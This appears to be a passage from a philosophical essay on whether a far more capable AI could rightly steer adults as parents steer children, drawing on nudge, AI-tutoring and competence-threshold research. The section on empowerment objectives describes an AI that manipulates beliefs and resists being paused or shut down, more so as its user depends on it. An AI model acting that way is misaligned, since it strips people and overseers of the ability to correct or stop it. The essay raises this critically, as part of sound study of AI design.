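Reading medical test results is a good example. Suppose 1% of the people who take a screening test have the disease, and the test detects 90% of cases but also comes back positive for 9% of healthy people. Many patients, and a fair number of doctors, conclude that someone who tests positive is probably ill. A nudge might make a second test the default, while a boost would teach people to think in whole numbers. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 9 of them test positive, as do about 89 of the 990 who are healthy. So only 9 of the 98 people who test positive are ill, or about 9%. Someone who learns this method can use it again on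 the next test, or on a prosecutor's claim about DNA evidence.

The schoolteacher's adviser could have offered a boost by teaching her that people tend to ask successful pilots about flying and seldom track down those who quit, then leaving her to find some of both. She might still have chosen flight school. A boost also needs the learner's cooperation, so it is hard to give in secret, which is a large part of why it appeals to people who worry about manipulation. But boosts take time. Few people want to study actuarial science before they join a pension scheme, and it would be odd to insist on it.

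Boosts should go on working after the trainer leaves, but a lasting effect doesn't prove that someone has learned something, because the effect of a default may last too. *The Effects of Nudges* (Van Rookhuijzen, De Vet and Adriaanse, 2021) reports three experiments, each with around 1,000 participants, that tested whether a default's influence lasts until the next day. In the first, participants chose between a seven-minute questionnaire and a twelve-minute one for the same pay. When the longer version was already ticked, 57.2% took it, compared with 50.9% when nothing was ticked. The next day no box was ticked for anyone, but the earlier default still appeared to influence the choice. A second experiment gave a similar result, while a third, on healthy food, found no carry-over.

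Van Rookhuijzen and colleagues found that a changed attitude might explain part of the effect. People who don't notice a nudge may infer from their own behaviour that they must like filling in long questionnaires, in which case they have acquired a preference but no skill. A superior mind could presumably produce such lasting changes very easily, so we should judge steering by whether the person has become better at choosing, including choosing something the helper didn't have in mind.

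### Whether good defaults make people worse at choosing

The philosopher Luc Bovens worried that nudges infantilise people. Someone whose surroundings always guide her to a good choice may gradually become less able to choose well on her own, much as a child would if her parents laid out her clothes until she was twenty.

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, has a similar worry about AI. A canteen or a pension form influences one kind of decision, but an AI that framed most of a person's choices could lead to what Koralus calls "autocomplete for life". Koralus argues that doing this for millions of people at once would also interfere with how societies learn, which depends on many people trying different things and correcting one another. Koralus still doesn't recommend doing without such systems, because modern life presents people with more decisions than they can handle,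 and those who refuse all help may become ineffective, especially if their competitors accept it.

An experiment by the economists Thomas de Haan and Jona Linde comes close to testing Bovens's worry directly. According to *Default options can lead to poorer choices* (2017), a news report from the Norwegian School of Economics, participants repeatedly chose among six options that were difficult to compare. For the first 25 rounds, one group had the best option as its default, while the control group had a random default, which was the best option only about one time in six. After that, everyone had random defaults.

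While the good defaults lasted, the group that had them almost always accepted them. After the switch, its members soon noticed the change and many stopped accepting the default, but they still chose worse than the control group. The published paper, *‘Good Nudge Lullaby’* (de Haan and Linde, 2018), attributes this to a stronger habit of following defaults. In an earlier version, *Nudge lullaby* (2011), the effect remained after the researchers controlled for a rough measure of effort, so laziness probably doesn't explain all of it. In that version, the effect also appeared in men but not in women, which is a reason for some caution about generalizing it.

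This supports Bovens only in part. If the participants had become worse at comparing options, that would be infantilisation in a fairly literal sense. But they may have compared options as well as ever and trusted the default for too long. Trusting it was reasonable after it had been right for 25 rounds. A warning that the defaults were now random could correct misplaced trust, whereas people who had lost a skill would need practice. The published account fits misplaced trust better. De Haan's own explanation is that people find options more attractive once they have chosen them.

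People don't accept every default. In *The impact of experience on the tendency to accept recommended defaults*, Roth, Waldman and Erev (2024) gave participants 100 choices between a recommended default and an alternative, and showed them after each choice what both would have paid. In one condition, the default always paid slightly more, and people accepted it 88% of the time. In the other, the default paid one point less than the alternative in 90% of rounds, but saved people from losing ten points in the remaining 10%. Accepting the default was still better by an average of a tenth of a point per round, but people did so only 36% of the time, less than the 50% expected from choosing at random. A second study, in which the default was already selected, gave nearly the same figures.

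So the participants were far from passive, but they learned mainly from what happened most often. An adviser that is usually right will keep their trust even if its rare errors are disastrous, because they will probably have seen few of them. But one that protects them from rare disasters will look wrong on most days and may lose their trust. Parents often have this second problem. A child who has left her bicycle unlocked forty times without losing it has some evidence that her father worries too much.

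There is also good evidence for relying on defaults. Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch (2024), in *The Double Dividend of Attention-Releasing Policies*, had people divide 60 seconds between two paid tasks, finding the largest of five sums and finding matching pairs of cards in a memory game. The sums came with a default answer. When they made this default more reliable, choices on the sums improved by 18%, and results in the memory game, which they had not changed, improved by 22%. People gave the sums 26% less of their attention and used the freed attention elsewhere. A busy parent with a sensible default pension may likewise have more time to think about schools.

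The claim that good defaults infantilise people is about what happens later, though, and Altmann and colleagues tested people while the good default was still there. By giving the sums less attention, people also missed the practice they would have needed to get better at them. That hardly matters for arithmetic in a laboratory, but it could matter a great deal for judging people or handling money.

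In the same experiment, the researchers also tried an approach that looks more like scaffolding, making the sums simpler instead of improving the default. This raised performance on the sums by 21% and in the memory game by 22%, about as much as the better default did. Simplifying the sums also halved the share of cases in which people ignored them, from 16% to 8%, whereas the better default gave people less reason to do them.

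### Learning with an AI helper

AI systems can now do schoolwork and programming for people who are supposed to be learning how, so researchers have been able to test in more realistic settings what happens when the help is removed.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) describes an experiment at a large high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, covering about 15% of the semester's curriculum. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which gave hints but withheld the answers. Afterwards, everyone took a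 test without AI.

KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those with textbooks, but scored 17% worse on the test. Students with the tutor solved 127% more practice problems than the textbook group and did about as well on the test. These percentages are relative, so if textbook students solved 30 of 100 practice problems, the plain chatbot's users would have solved about 44 and the tutor's users about 68.

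Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the plain chatbot as a "crutch". This is closer to what Bovens feared than the default experiment is, because the students knew less mathematics and the test gave them no bad advice to trust.

The tutor seems to have prevented nearly all the harm by withholding answers, which is encouraging for anyone designing a helper that teaches. But although its students solved more than twice as many practice problems as students with a textbook, the test did not detect that they had learned any more. Anyone who watched only the practice sessions would have thought that both chatbots worked and that the tutor worked better. Training a system on practice scores would not have favored teaching over giving hints that were nearly answers.

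Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar test on adults. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly and had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete, correct code for both. All 52 then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

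The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, a difference of 0.738 standard deviations. Shen and Tamkin put the gap at 17%, and Anthropic, the AI company where they did the work, gives the averages as 50% and 67%, though 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15%. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had no obvious reason to want this result. The gap was widest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which fits the part of the tutoring rule about letting learners fail.

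The assistant did not clearly save time either. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily have been chance. Some participants spent up to eleven minutes writing questions. But four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

People used the assistant in very different ways. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group into six patterns:

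| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
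| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The people who had the assistant write code and then asked it questions did almost the same thing as those who handed everything over, except that they checked their own understanding. Their average quiz score was more than twice as high, but there were only two of them. Participants also chose for themselves how to use the assistant. Curious or able programmers may ask more questions and do better on quizzes anyway, so the table doesn't show that asking questions would have raised the others' scores. The random assignment does show that giving people this assistant, and letting them use it as they liked, reduced how much they learned.

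In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of participants in the group told not to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after more explicit warnings. They were crowd workers doing a paid task, so the results may reflect a wish to save effort more than dependence on AI. But scaffolding requires someone to withdraw the help, and learners probably can't be relied on to do that themselves.

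Neither experiment lasted long. The programmers took the quiz straight after the task, so nobody knows whether the gap would have closed over a month of ordinary work. Both experiments also used early assistants that responded only when asked. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents that write code on their own, because writing a question at least makes people think about the problem. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, a later paper from April 2026, also reports that people do worse on their own after using AI, and adds that they persist less.

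Some of the evidence that Shen and Tamkin review is milder. In one study, consultants without technical training could do data science with AI but not after it was taken away, and the researchers called the AI an "exoskeleton". People who take off an exoskeleton are no weaker than before they put it on. That may be fine for a skill the person never wanted. It becomes a problem when the person would otherwise have been practising, as the Turkish students would, or when she needs the skill to check the helper's work.

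### Writing the aim as an objective

An AI that optimises something needs a measure of success, and "help people run their own lives" is too vague to be one. Researchers have tried to make it precise with a quantity from information theory called empowerment. A person's empowerment is the maximum information that her actions can carry about later states of the world. In symbols,

E = max I(A; S′)

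where A is what she does and S′ is the state of the world at some later time. I(A; S′) is the mutual information between them, or how much someone could learn about the later state by knowing what she did. The maximum is over all the ways she could distribute her choices among the actions open to her.

Someone who can reliably bring about any of n outcomes has log₂ n bits of empowerment, which is 1 bit for two outcomes and 2 bits for four. Empowerment is lower when actions are unreliable. If a person has two buttons, and each produces its intended outcome 90% of the time and the other button's outcome 10% of the time, she has only about 0.53 bits. If the odds are the same whichever button she presses, she has none.

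Suppose a baker gets an AI helper that deals with suppliers, permits and accounts. With the helper, she could bring about any of 16 outcomes for her business by next year, which is 4 bits. On the day it arrives, she could manage four without it, such as staying put, moving, taking on a partner or selling, which is 2 bits. After a year of leaving everything but the baking to the helper, she no longer knows her suppliers or understands her accounts. Without the helper, she could then only carry on as before or close, which is 1 bit.

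An objective that measures her empowerment with the helper present rises from 2 bits to 4 on the first day and stays there. By that measure the year was a complete success, even though what she could do alone fell by half. The Turkish practice scores were misleading in the same way, because they measured the student and the chatbot together.

It seems more sensible to combine two measures, what she can do with the helper and what she could do without it. Using only the second would reward a helper that refused to touch the accounts on the night before the tax deadline, since the crisis might teach her something. Imagine another helper that spends part of the year teaching her. Because the lessons take time, she can reach only eight outcomes with it, but she can reach the same eight without it, so both measures give 3 bits. If w is the weight on the measure with the helper present, the teaching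 helper scores 3 and the one that does everything scores 4w + 1(1 − w), or 1 + 3w. The teaching helper scores higher if w is below two-thirds.

The chance that the helper will be available when she needs it may seem a natural choice for w. If the helper works 99% of the time, doing everything scores 3.97 and teaching scores 3. A very reliable helper therefore has little reason to teach her unless its designer also values her managing alone for its own sake.

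Empowerment also doesn't measure how a person actually decides, which matters for the comparison with parents. The formula takes the maximum over everything she could do, so the schoolteacher's empowerment was the same before and after her adviser rearranged the page. The formula also treats all outcomes as equal, so a choice among sixteen flavours of ice cream counts as 4 bits and a choice between marrying and not marrying counts as 1.

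Some proposals address part of this by measuring power over goals. Heitzig and Potham, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), define a person's power roughly as her ability to attain a wide variety of goals, then add up power across people and over time. Their AI would "softly" maximise this total, favouring actions that increase it without pursuing the maximum regardless of the consequences. They worked through simple model situations and tested a learning system in a gridworld, a small simulated world of squares. The incentives they count as desirable include allowing for people's limited rationality, for example by offering many options but not an overwhelming number. This improves on counting outcomes, because a baker facing ten thousand supplier contracts may be less able to get what she wants than one facing ten.

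*Model-Based Soft Maximization* acknowledges that its approach could also create less welcome incentives. The AI might manipulate people's beliefs, refuse to let anyone pause or destroy it, widen the gap between its own power and that of individual people, or shift power from some people to others. Because it would do these things only when they increased total human power, Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether to call them undesirable. They ask others to look independently for faults in the whole approach. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops the idea further, with more attention to sharing power fairly across people and time, but still lists manipulation and resistance to being paused as possible results.

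How far ahead the AI looks also affects whether it acts like the parent who teaches or the parent who drives. *A Fair Objective* has one setting for how much weight distant goals get in measuring a person's power and another for how much the AI cares about her power in later years. Suppose lessons in doing her own accounts would reduce the baker's power by 2 bits this year and increase it by 1 bit in every year after that. If the AI gives each year 90% as much weight as the one before, the later gains add up to 0.9 / (1 − 0.9), or 9 bits, so it teaches her. If it gives each year half as much weight as the one before, the gains add up to only 1 bit, so it does the accounts itself.

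The baker's case also shows why a helper's refusal to be paused matters. If she had switched the helper off on the day it arrived, she would have lost 2 bits. A year later she would lose 3, because she can do less without it. A helper with this kind of objective therefore has more reason to resist being switched off as she becomes more dependent on it, and it could truthfully tell her that it was protecting her power to run her own business.

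## Whether an ordinary adult is a child beside a superior mind

A helper that builds a person's abilities still needs a reason to steer her in the meantime. The usual reason for steering children is that they cannot yet judge for themselves. An ordinary adult can, by the standards people apply to one another, so an advocate of a parental AI has to argue that those standards change when a much abler mind arrives. The strength of that argument depends on whether a person's incompetence is judged by her own abilities alone or by comparison with whoever might steer her.

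### The Namuh

Schrag (1977), in *The Child in the Moral Order*, begins with an explorer's account of a society called the Namuh, which has two classes, the Tluda and the Dlihc. The Tluda are on average stronger, cleverer and better informed. They feed and protect the Dlihc of their own household, who in return obey them and adopt their religion. The Dlihc may enjoy themselves only within limits that vary between households and often from day to day. The Tluda punish them on flimsy evidence, without anything like a trial. They tell the explorer that the Dlihc cannot choose what is best for themselves, that the punishments come from love, and that the Dlihc eventually go free. The explorer has doubts, because in two months he sees only one Dlihc released, and that one looks more like a Tluda.

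The names are "human", "adult" and "child" spelled backwards. Schrag thinks almost every moral philosopher since Kant would condemn the Namuh, even if they freed the Dlihc after a decade or two. Yet the same philosophers accept this treatment of children, usually without saying much about what makes children different.

A trait that justified treating children and adults differently would have to appear fairly suddenly, affect whether someone can live without a guardian, and arrive at about the age of majority, which Schrag takes to be twenty-one. Walking and talking come too early, since most children have the basics by six. Puberty is closer to the right age, but it seems to have little to do with needing a guardian, except that larger people are harder to control by force. People also start to support themselves at about the right age, but a small child might earn a living as a model,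 and many sick or unemployed adults can't earn a living but don't need a guardian.

Rationality is the usual basis for distinguishing adults from children. If it means understanding one's situation and weighing up what to do, it is clearly relevant, but it develops gradually. Some older adults may be as far ahead of a typical twenty-one-year-old as she is ahead of a twelve-year-old. Schrag also considers a more exact criterion, the last stage of mental development in Jean Piaget's theory, which starts at about twelve. Psychologists can test for it by asking someone to work out what affects the swing of a pendulum. But some people who can do this are very bad at acting on their conclusions, while children orphaned by war have managed to look after themselves. By the 1970s there was also evidence that many adults never reach this stage.

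Schrag concludes that no trait meets all three requirements. This seems right about a line near age twenty-one, but it doesn't show that children and adults are much alike. The change from child to adult can be gradual and still be large, and a four-year-old is far behind a forty-year-old on nearly everything in the list.

If children differ from adults only in degree, the natural defence of parental control is that inexperienced people left to themselves will probably end up unhappy. Schrag finds this attractive but notices that if future happiness is the test, farsighted people may also restrain ordinary adults. They might see that these adults will bitterly regret their choices about diet or family planning in twenty years, just as parents can see that a child will regret leaving school. Schrag considered this a remote possibility in 1977, but the schoolteacher's adviser fits the description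 of the farsighted quite well.

Aiming at future freedom instead doesn't help much. Dworkin proposed allowing paternalism only where it preserves a wider range of freedom for the person herself. Schrag objects that this might justify banning certain foods now so that people have more choices after sixty. The empowerment formula would make "range of freedom" more exact, but it might well support the ban, since people who die at fifty-eight have no options after that.

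### Reasons to keep the line anyway

Schrag still recommends a firm boundary between childhood and adulthood, although perhaps at fourteen or fifteen, partly because most adults probably are the best judges of their own interests. Nor could anybody find benevolent "parents" for the adults who are not. Judging by history, such guardians would exploit their wards, because they would lack the natural sympathy that restrains real parents. People's beliefs about the boundary also affect how they treat each other, so a society that stopped believing in it would lose some of its protection against paternalism. Schrag allows that the boundary may be a "noble lie", but one that everybody believes for their own good.

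Advocates of a parental AI would dispute the first two reasons. They expect a machine that judges people's interests better than people do, and Hinton proposes a maternal instinct to supply the missing sympathy. The point about beliefs is harder to dismiss, but it isn't clear how it would restrain the AI. A noble lie works only on those who believe it, and a superior mind that knew Schrag's article presumably wouldn't.

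A superior mind could still treat the boundary as a useful rule, as a driver may respect a speed limit while knowing that someone chose it because it was a round number. But a driver who is sure the road is clear has less reason to respect the limit, and a superior mind would often be that sure of its own judgment. The boundary would be safer if it had a justification besides guardians' tendency to make mistakes.

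### Enough ability

Daniel Wikler, a philosopher who writes on medical ethics, suggested one such basis in 1979. Cofnas (2020), in *Coercive paternalism and the intelligence continuum*, sets out Wikler's argument before attacking it. Wikler accepts that intelligence varies continuously, but points out that any particular task requires a certain level of it, and that having more than enough doesn't make a person more competent at the task. People of normal intelligence can perform the tasks that life in modern society requires, so they are all equally equipped to run their own lives, even if some are much cleverer than others. People below that level may be subject to paternalism.

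A competence threshold is a level of ability above which a person may decide for herself, no matter how much more capable others are. For example, two people who can add up a restaurant bill are equally able to pay for their own lunch. If one is an accountant who adds faster, that doesn't entitle him to control the other's money.

Feinberg adopted the argument in *Harm to Self*. For him, the task in question is living one's own life according to one's own values, and people above the threshold are "deemed no more competent (qualified) than the others" to do it. "Qualified" here concerns who is entitled to decide, so Feinberg can admit that someone who lives adequately could nearly always live better, and that a cleverer person might manage her life better than she does. Similarly, a rally driver handles a car far better than most licence holders, but may not take the wheel from them.

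If an adult counted as a child whenever a superior mind was present, a person's freedom would depend on who else was around. A man who was free to choose his own doctor on Monday could lose that freedom on Tuesday because someone far more intelligent had moved in next door, even though he himself had not changed. Locke rejected this view in the case of fathers and grown sons.

### Estlund's two conditions

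The political philosopher David Estlund gives the threshold a more exact place in the argument. Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, starts from a presumption that nobody may interfere with choices that concern only the chooser, and then allows an exception. Paternalism is sometimes justified when both of these are true:

1. The person falls below some threshold of competence.
2. Interference would avoid serious error to a sufficient degree.

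Estlund calls this the "competence gap proviso" but warns that the name is misleading, because being more competent does not entitle an agent to interfere with another who is already quite competent.

Some invented scores show what difference this makes. Suppose an ordinary adult scores 100 for the ability to run a life, an eight-year-old scores 40, and a superior mind scores 1,000. The threshold is 70. Under a purely comparative rule, anyone may steer a person who scores at least 50 points less. The two-condition rule also requires that the person score below 70. (The difference in scores stands in here for the errors that interference would avoid, although a very able guardian might avoid few of them if people resented it and did the opposite of what it wanted.)

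| Who would steer whom | Scores | Comparative rule | Two-condition rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent and an eight-year-old | 100 and 40 | Permitted | Permitted |
| A ten-year-old and her eight-year-old brother | 50 and 40 | Not permitted | Not permitted |
| A superior mind and an ordinary adult | 1,000 and 100 | Permitted | Not permitted |
| A superior mind and an exceptionally able adult | 1,000 and 160 | Permitted | Not permitted |

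Changing the required gap doesn't fix the comparative rule. If a gap of 60 points lets a parent steer a child, a gap of 900 lets the AI steer the parent. Requiring a gap of more than 900 would protect the parent, but it would also stop parents from steering their children. Under the two-condition rule, the AI can't steer an adult who scores above 70, however high its own score is.

The first premise of the parental argument, that a child is less competent than her parent, is therefore too weak to support steering. The premise should be that the child is not competent enough to run her own life. However capable AI becomes, its ability alone cannot make that true of an adult.

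The protection is less secure in politics, which is Estlund's main interest. A vote affects other people, so a bad voter has a weaker claim to be left alone than someone who manages his own money badly. A superior mind might therefore let the schoolteacher choose her career but take away her say over how the country trains its pilots. Estlund asks whether a large enough competence gap could justify epistocracy (rule by those who know better), even if people have a right not to live under laws that others have more power to make. He thinks democrats must address the question, though they may have a good answer.

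### What the ability consists of

So far, the threshold is only a number on an invented scale, but Bromwich and Millum (2026) suggest what it might measure in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*. On their view, a person has a claim against paternalism once she can be responsible for what she does. She must be able to understand the relevant information, or the consequences of not having it. She must also be able to see how it applies to her, reason from her own values, and decide on that basis.

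They argue that well-being cannot support this claim. Running one's own life is good for a person, but so are health and solvency, and a careful paternalist will have counted all of them before interfering. If the total still favours interference, repeating that choice is valuable won't give him a reason to stop. But if a responsible adult accepts the consequences of refusing his help, he should normally leave the harm to her out of his calculation. This is a good reply to a superior mind because the schoolteacher doesn't have to claim that she knows better than her adviser what will make her happy.

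Bromwich and Millum hold that a person's competence to make a decision depends on how difficult the decision is, not how dangerous. They imagine a young woman with a mild cognitive impairment and acute appendicitis. Refusing surgery could kill her, but the decision is simple and she understands it. An extra X-ray carries very little risk, but to decide whether to have one she would have to compare a small chance of catching a misdiagnosis with a tiny increase in the risk of cancer and a charge on her insurance, which she cannot do. On this view, a superior mind could not take a decision away from an adult merely because a great deal depended on it. It would have to show that the adult couldn't understand the decision.

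Many decisions would be too complicated for an ordinary adult to follow in full, but this doesn't always put her below the threshold. Suppose the teacher's prospects as a pilot depend on an economic forecast that no human can check. She can understand that she can't assess the forecast, that the adviser is usually right about such things, and that she may be out of work at forty. If she still wants to fly, she seems capable of taking responsibility for the result. People similarly agree to operations without understanding the chemistry of the anaesthetic.

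In another of Bromwich and Millum's cases, Medhi, a man with moderate dementia, wants to join an early trial of a cancer drug. Doctors have told him repeatedly that the trial's main purpose is to find out what the drug does to the body, but he remains convinced that it will cure him. He misunderstands what kind of choice he faces. Bromwich and Millum think someone else should help decide about the trial, although Medhi may still choose to give blood, as he has for years. If a superior mind offered adults choices whose basic nature they could not grasp even after patient explanation, they might be in Medhi's position for those choices.

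Being above the threshold doesn't protect people absolutely, either. Bromwich and Millum accept that a minor interference with a competent adult may be permissible if it prevents especially grave harm. Between humans this exception rarely applies, because people don't foresee most disasters. A mind that foresaw thousands of them could justify a small interference every day, and together these might greatly restrict a person's life. Keeping the exception rare would require limiting how often a guardian could interfere, as well as how much each time.

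### Adults who may already be below the line

Cofnas objects that Wikler and Feinberg cite no evidence for their assumption that nearly all adults can cope with modern life. His own evidence comes partly from the National Adult Literacy Survey, which sorted Americans into five levels by the hardest problems they could solve with at least 80% accuracy. About 16% were at the lowest level for understanding documents, where a typical task is finding the expiry date on a driving licence. About 77% were below the level needed to work out the wait for a bus from a fairly complicated timetable.

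More worryingly, 51 of 114 people with diabetes in one survey did not know how to recognise and respond to signs of low blood sugar. Among 2,659 outpatients at two public hospitals, 41.6% could not understand directions for taking medicine on an empty stomach. Cofnas concludes that differences in intelligence within the normal range greatly affect how well people can look after themselves, and that coercion is sometimes appropriate to stop less intelligent people from harming themselves. He supports bans on smoking and predatory lending, for example, though these would apply to everyone.

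The figures are evidence against the idea that normal adults can manage every task modern society sets them, but weaker evidence about whether they can run their own lives. Someone who solves seven out of ten timetable problems counts as unable to solve them, and a traveller who can't read a timetable can ask the driver. The survey tested what people could work out from a piece of paper, whereas much of managing one's life is knowing when to ask. Low blood sugar is a better example for Cofnas, because there may be no time to ask, and some of the patients who didn't know the signs had attended classes on the subject. But that is a reason to help them with their diabetes, and is little evidence about whether they should choose their own jobs or friends.

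Cofnas could reply that extra ability never stops being useful. In a study of Australian military recruits, each additional IQ point was associated with a 1% lower risk of dying by the age of forty from causes other than combat. This counts against the view that people above the threshold will do equally well, but Feinberg claims only that they are equally entitled to try. If longer lives were enough to justify steering people, cleverer adults would already be justified in steering the rest, without any superior mind.

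Sarah Conly, a philosopher who defends coercive paternalism, tries to avoid a ruling class of clever people. In a passage Cofnas quotes, she bases the case for paternalism on "shared fallibility", since lawmakers have the same biases as everyone else and are only less tempted when they write the law. Cofnas thinks people are less equal than Conly suggests. Whoever is right about humans, Conly's reassurance would not extend to a superior mind, which would steer people because it did not share their limitations.

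### When the tasks get harder

The ability needed to make a sensible choice can change while people stay the same. Cofnas describes a study of Scots born in 1921, in which people who took up smoking had about the same childhood IQ scores as people who never did. By the 1970s, when the dangers were well known, the smokers who had quit averaged 5.2 points higher than those who still smoked. One explanation is that a sensible decision about cigarettes now depended on understanding statistical evidence about the distant future.

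*Human Enhancement Ethics* (Bostrom and Savulescu, 2008) summarises a chapter by Wikler, from a collection usually dated to 2009, in which he imagines a society where a large population has enhanced minds. These people are as far above today's normal adults as normal adults are above people now judged mentally incompetent, whom the law may bar from voting, making some financial decisions and even moving about freely. Wikler asks whether the enhanced could rightly impose similar restrictions on everyone else. He tentatively answers that they could, and that in some circumstances they might even have a duty to do so.

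A comparative rule would immediately make an ordinary adult a child beside a superior mind, but Wikler's threshold leads to the same result. The enhanced would probably rebuild society around tasks that suited them. Ordinary adults might then struggle, as someone with a mild intellectual disability may manage well on a farm but struggle in a large city. If the threshold rises from 70 to 150, an adult who scores 100 falls below it, even though her abilities haven't changed. A superior mind with a score of 1,000 could help her avoid serious errors, so both of Estlund's conditions hold. Her neighbour, who scores 160, keeps his freedom unless the threshold rises above his score too.

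Gentzel's 2023 reply to Wikler defends the classical liberal view that competent people may restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good, but enhanced people may not do the same to normal people. This is a good answer to anyone who relies on the difference in ability. It is incomplete if the threshold for competence has risen, because Wikler can then say that normal adults have become incompetent in the sense that liberals already recognise.

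A liberal might answer that the threshold is still 70 and only particular tasks have become harder. If competence means being able to form aims, understand reasons and answer for one's actions, an adult has it on a farm, in a city and among superior minds. This view protects her freedom, but that includes the freedom to sign financial contracts that she cannot understand and that may ruin her. Applying the rule task by task would be more plausible. If choosing a flat still requires a score of 60 and choosing a pension now requires 150, the AI may have grounds to steer her pension but not where she lives. But few decisions stay separate for long. An AI that controlled her pension would influence when she could retire and perhaps which flat she could afford.

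### Being in the middle of a life

Andrew Franklin-Hall gives a different reason for not treating adults as children. He argues that an adult's claim to run her own life rests on her stage of life as well as her ability. Even if two people have the same general capacities, it could be right to treat the one at the beginning of life more paternalistically than the one in the middle.

This would explain why a society can require a bright fifteen-year-old to stay at school without sending back every adult who reasons no better than she does. The girl is still preparing for a life that is mostly ahead of her, but anyone who took over the adult's decisions would interrupt a life he has built over decades, with a marriage, debts, a trade and other commitments. On this view, the schoolteacher would not become a child even if an AI were as far ahead of her as she is of her pupils.

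Ability still matters, though, whatever a person's stage of life. A man of seventy with severe dementia is long past childhood and may still need someone to decide for him. It is also unclear how much protection an adult's stage of life gives her when the world around her becomes too difficult, but it may at least affect the kind of help she is due. People who move abroad often cannot read a lease or fill in a tax form in their new country, and for a while they may be less capable there than a local twelve-year-old. Others usually help by finding them an interpreter, and it would be insulting to control their daily lives as a parent would.

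### Who sets the difficulty

If a landlord had all his leases translated into Latin, his tenants really would be unable to judge them, but he could not use that as a reason to make their housing decisions for them, because he caused it. Mill argued similarly that society may not use its own failures in education as a reason to control adults. A superior mind that designed contracts, forms and pensions people could not understand would be in the landlord's position, even if its only aim had been efficiency.

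There may not always be anyone like the landlord. *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement* (Bognar, 2025) considers how an enhanced elite and a large underclass of ordinary people might emerge within a decent liberal democracy. Tasks might become harder in a similar way, through many separate improvements that people mostly wanted. A new treatment could save lives but be far more complicated to decide on than the one it replaced. Patients who blocked it because they couldn't understand it would keep their independence, but some of them could die as a result.

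Wikler recognised in 1979 that how demanding a society should be is a question of distributive justice. A simpler society lets more people run their own lives, but its abler members may lose something. The people who set today's level of difficulty have mostly been of normal ability, and they have not kept everything simple enough for people with intellectual disabilities. This makes it awkward for them to demand that superior minds keep everything simple for normal adults. If they think that demand would be fair, they probably owe a simpler society to the people who need one now.

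More capable technology doesn't have to be harder to use. Drivers of the Model T Ford had to adjust the ignition timing by hand. Modern engines are far more complicated, but drivers need to know much less about them. A superior mind could similarly offer pensions with a few understandable choices and handle the complexity out of sight. This would lower the threshold, although people would have to trust that the choices they saw matched what the system did.

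Support could also raise what a person can do. In the invented scores, an adult at 100 falls short of a threshold of 150. She would meet the threshold if the task were redesigned to require only 90, or if an assistant explained things well enough to bring her to 155. With the redesigned task, she would still meet the threshold when the assistant isn't there. But an explanation can be tailored to one person, and it leaves the harder task available to people who want it.

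Both possibilities suggest adding a third condition to Estlund's two, that no affordable simplification or support would bring the person above the threshold. The landlord fails this condition because he could have the leases translated back. A superior mind would often fail it too, because a mind that can design a bewildering pension can presumably design a clear one. People would still disagree about what was affordable, for example about whether to accept a slightly lower return for a pension its owner could understand. Unless they settled that question themselves, the superior mind would be deciding how much of their freedom was worth the expense.

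## Dependence with no end in sight

Simpler tasks or better explanations might keep an ordinary adult above the competence threshold this year, but the AI that looks after her may keep changing. A mother has finished growing up by the time her child starts school, whereas an AI that helps design its successors could still be improving when the person it looks after is ninety. That person could learn something every year and still fall further behind the AI.

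### Gaps that close, stay or widen

Not everyone who needs care becomes as capable as the person who provides it. An eight-year-old will probably manage as well as her mother in ten or fifteen years. A man with a lifelong intellectual disability goes on learning, but he may always want his sister's help with a lease. A retired builder with dementia may run his own finances at seventy but be unable to follow a bank statement at seventy-five, so the gap between him and the daughter who cares for him grows every year.

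On the invented scale used earlier, an ordinary adult scores 100, and anyone who scores at least 70 may decide for herself. Over ten years, the scores might change like this:

| Who gets help, and from whom | Scores now | Scores in ten years | Gap now | Gap in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A child, from her mother | 40 and 100 | 95 and 100 | 60 | 5 |
| A man with an intellectual disability, from his sister | 55 and 100 | 60 and 100 | 45 | 40 |
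| A father with dementia, from his daughter | 80 and 100 | 20 and 100 | 20 | 80 |
| An ordinary adult, from a self-improving AI | 100 and 1,000 | 105 and 50,000 | 900 | 49,895 |

The adult with the AI most resembles the father with dementia if we consider only the gap. But he falls behind because he is losing abilities, while she has gained a few points and falls behind only because the AI has gained more. He drops below the threshold of 70, but she stays above it unless life gets complicated enough to raise it. If the AI stopped improving, her position would be more like that of the man and his sister. Her position doesn't match the child's in either forecast.

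Developmental paternalism justifies steering people on the grounds that it builds their capacities, so it covers the child but not the builder. A mother who makes her daughter practise reading can point to the sixty or seventy years in which the girl will use the skill. The builder's daughter can't point to any such future benefit when she takes away his car keys. She may still be right to take them, because he could kill himself or somebody else, but this is protection, and he won't gain any independence later in return. If she also stops his evening walks because he once got lost, the extra safety has to be worth more to him than the walks are now.

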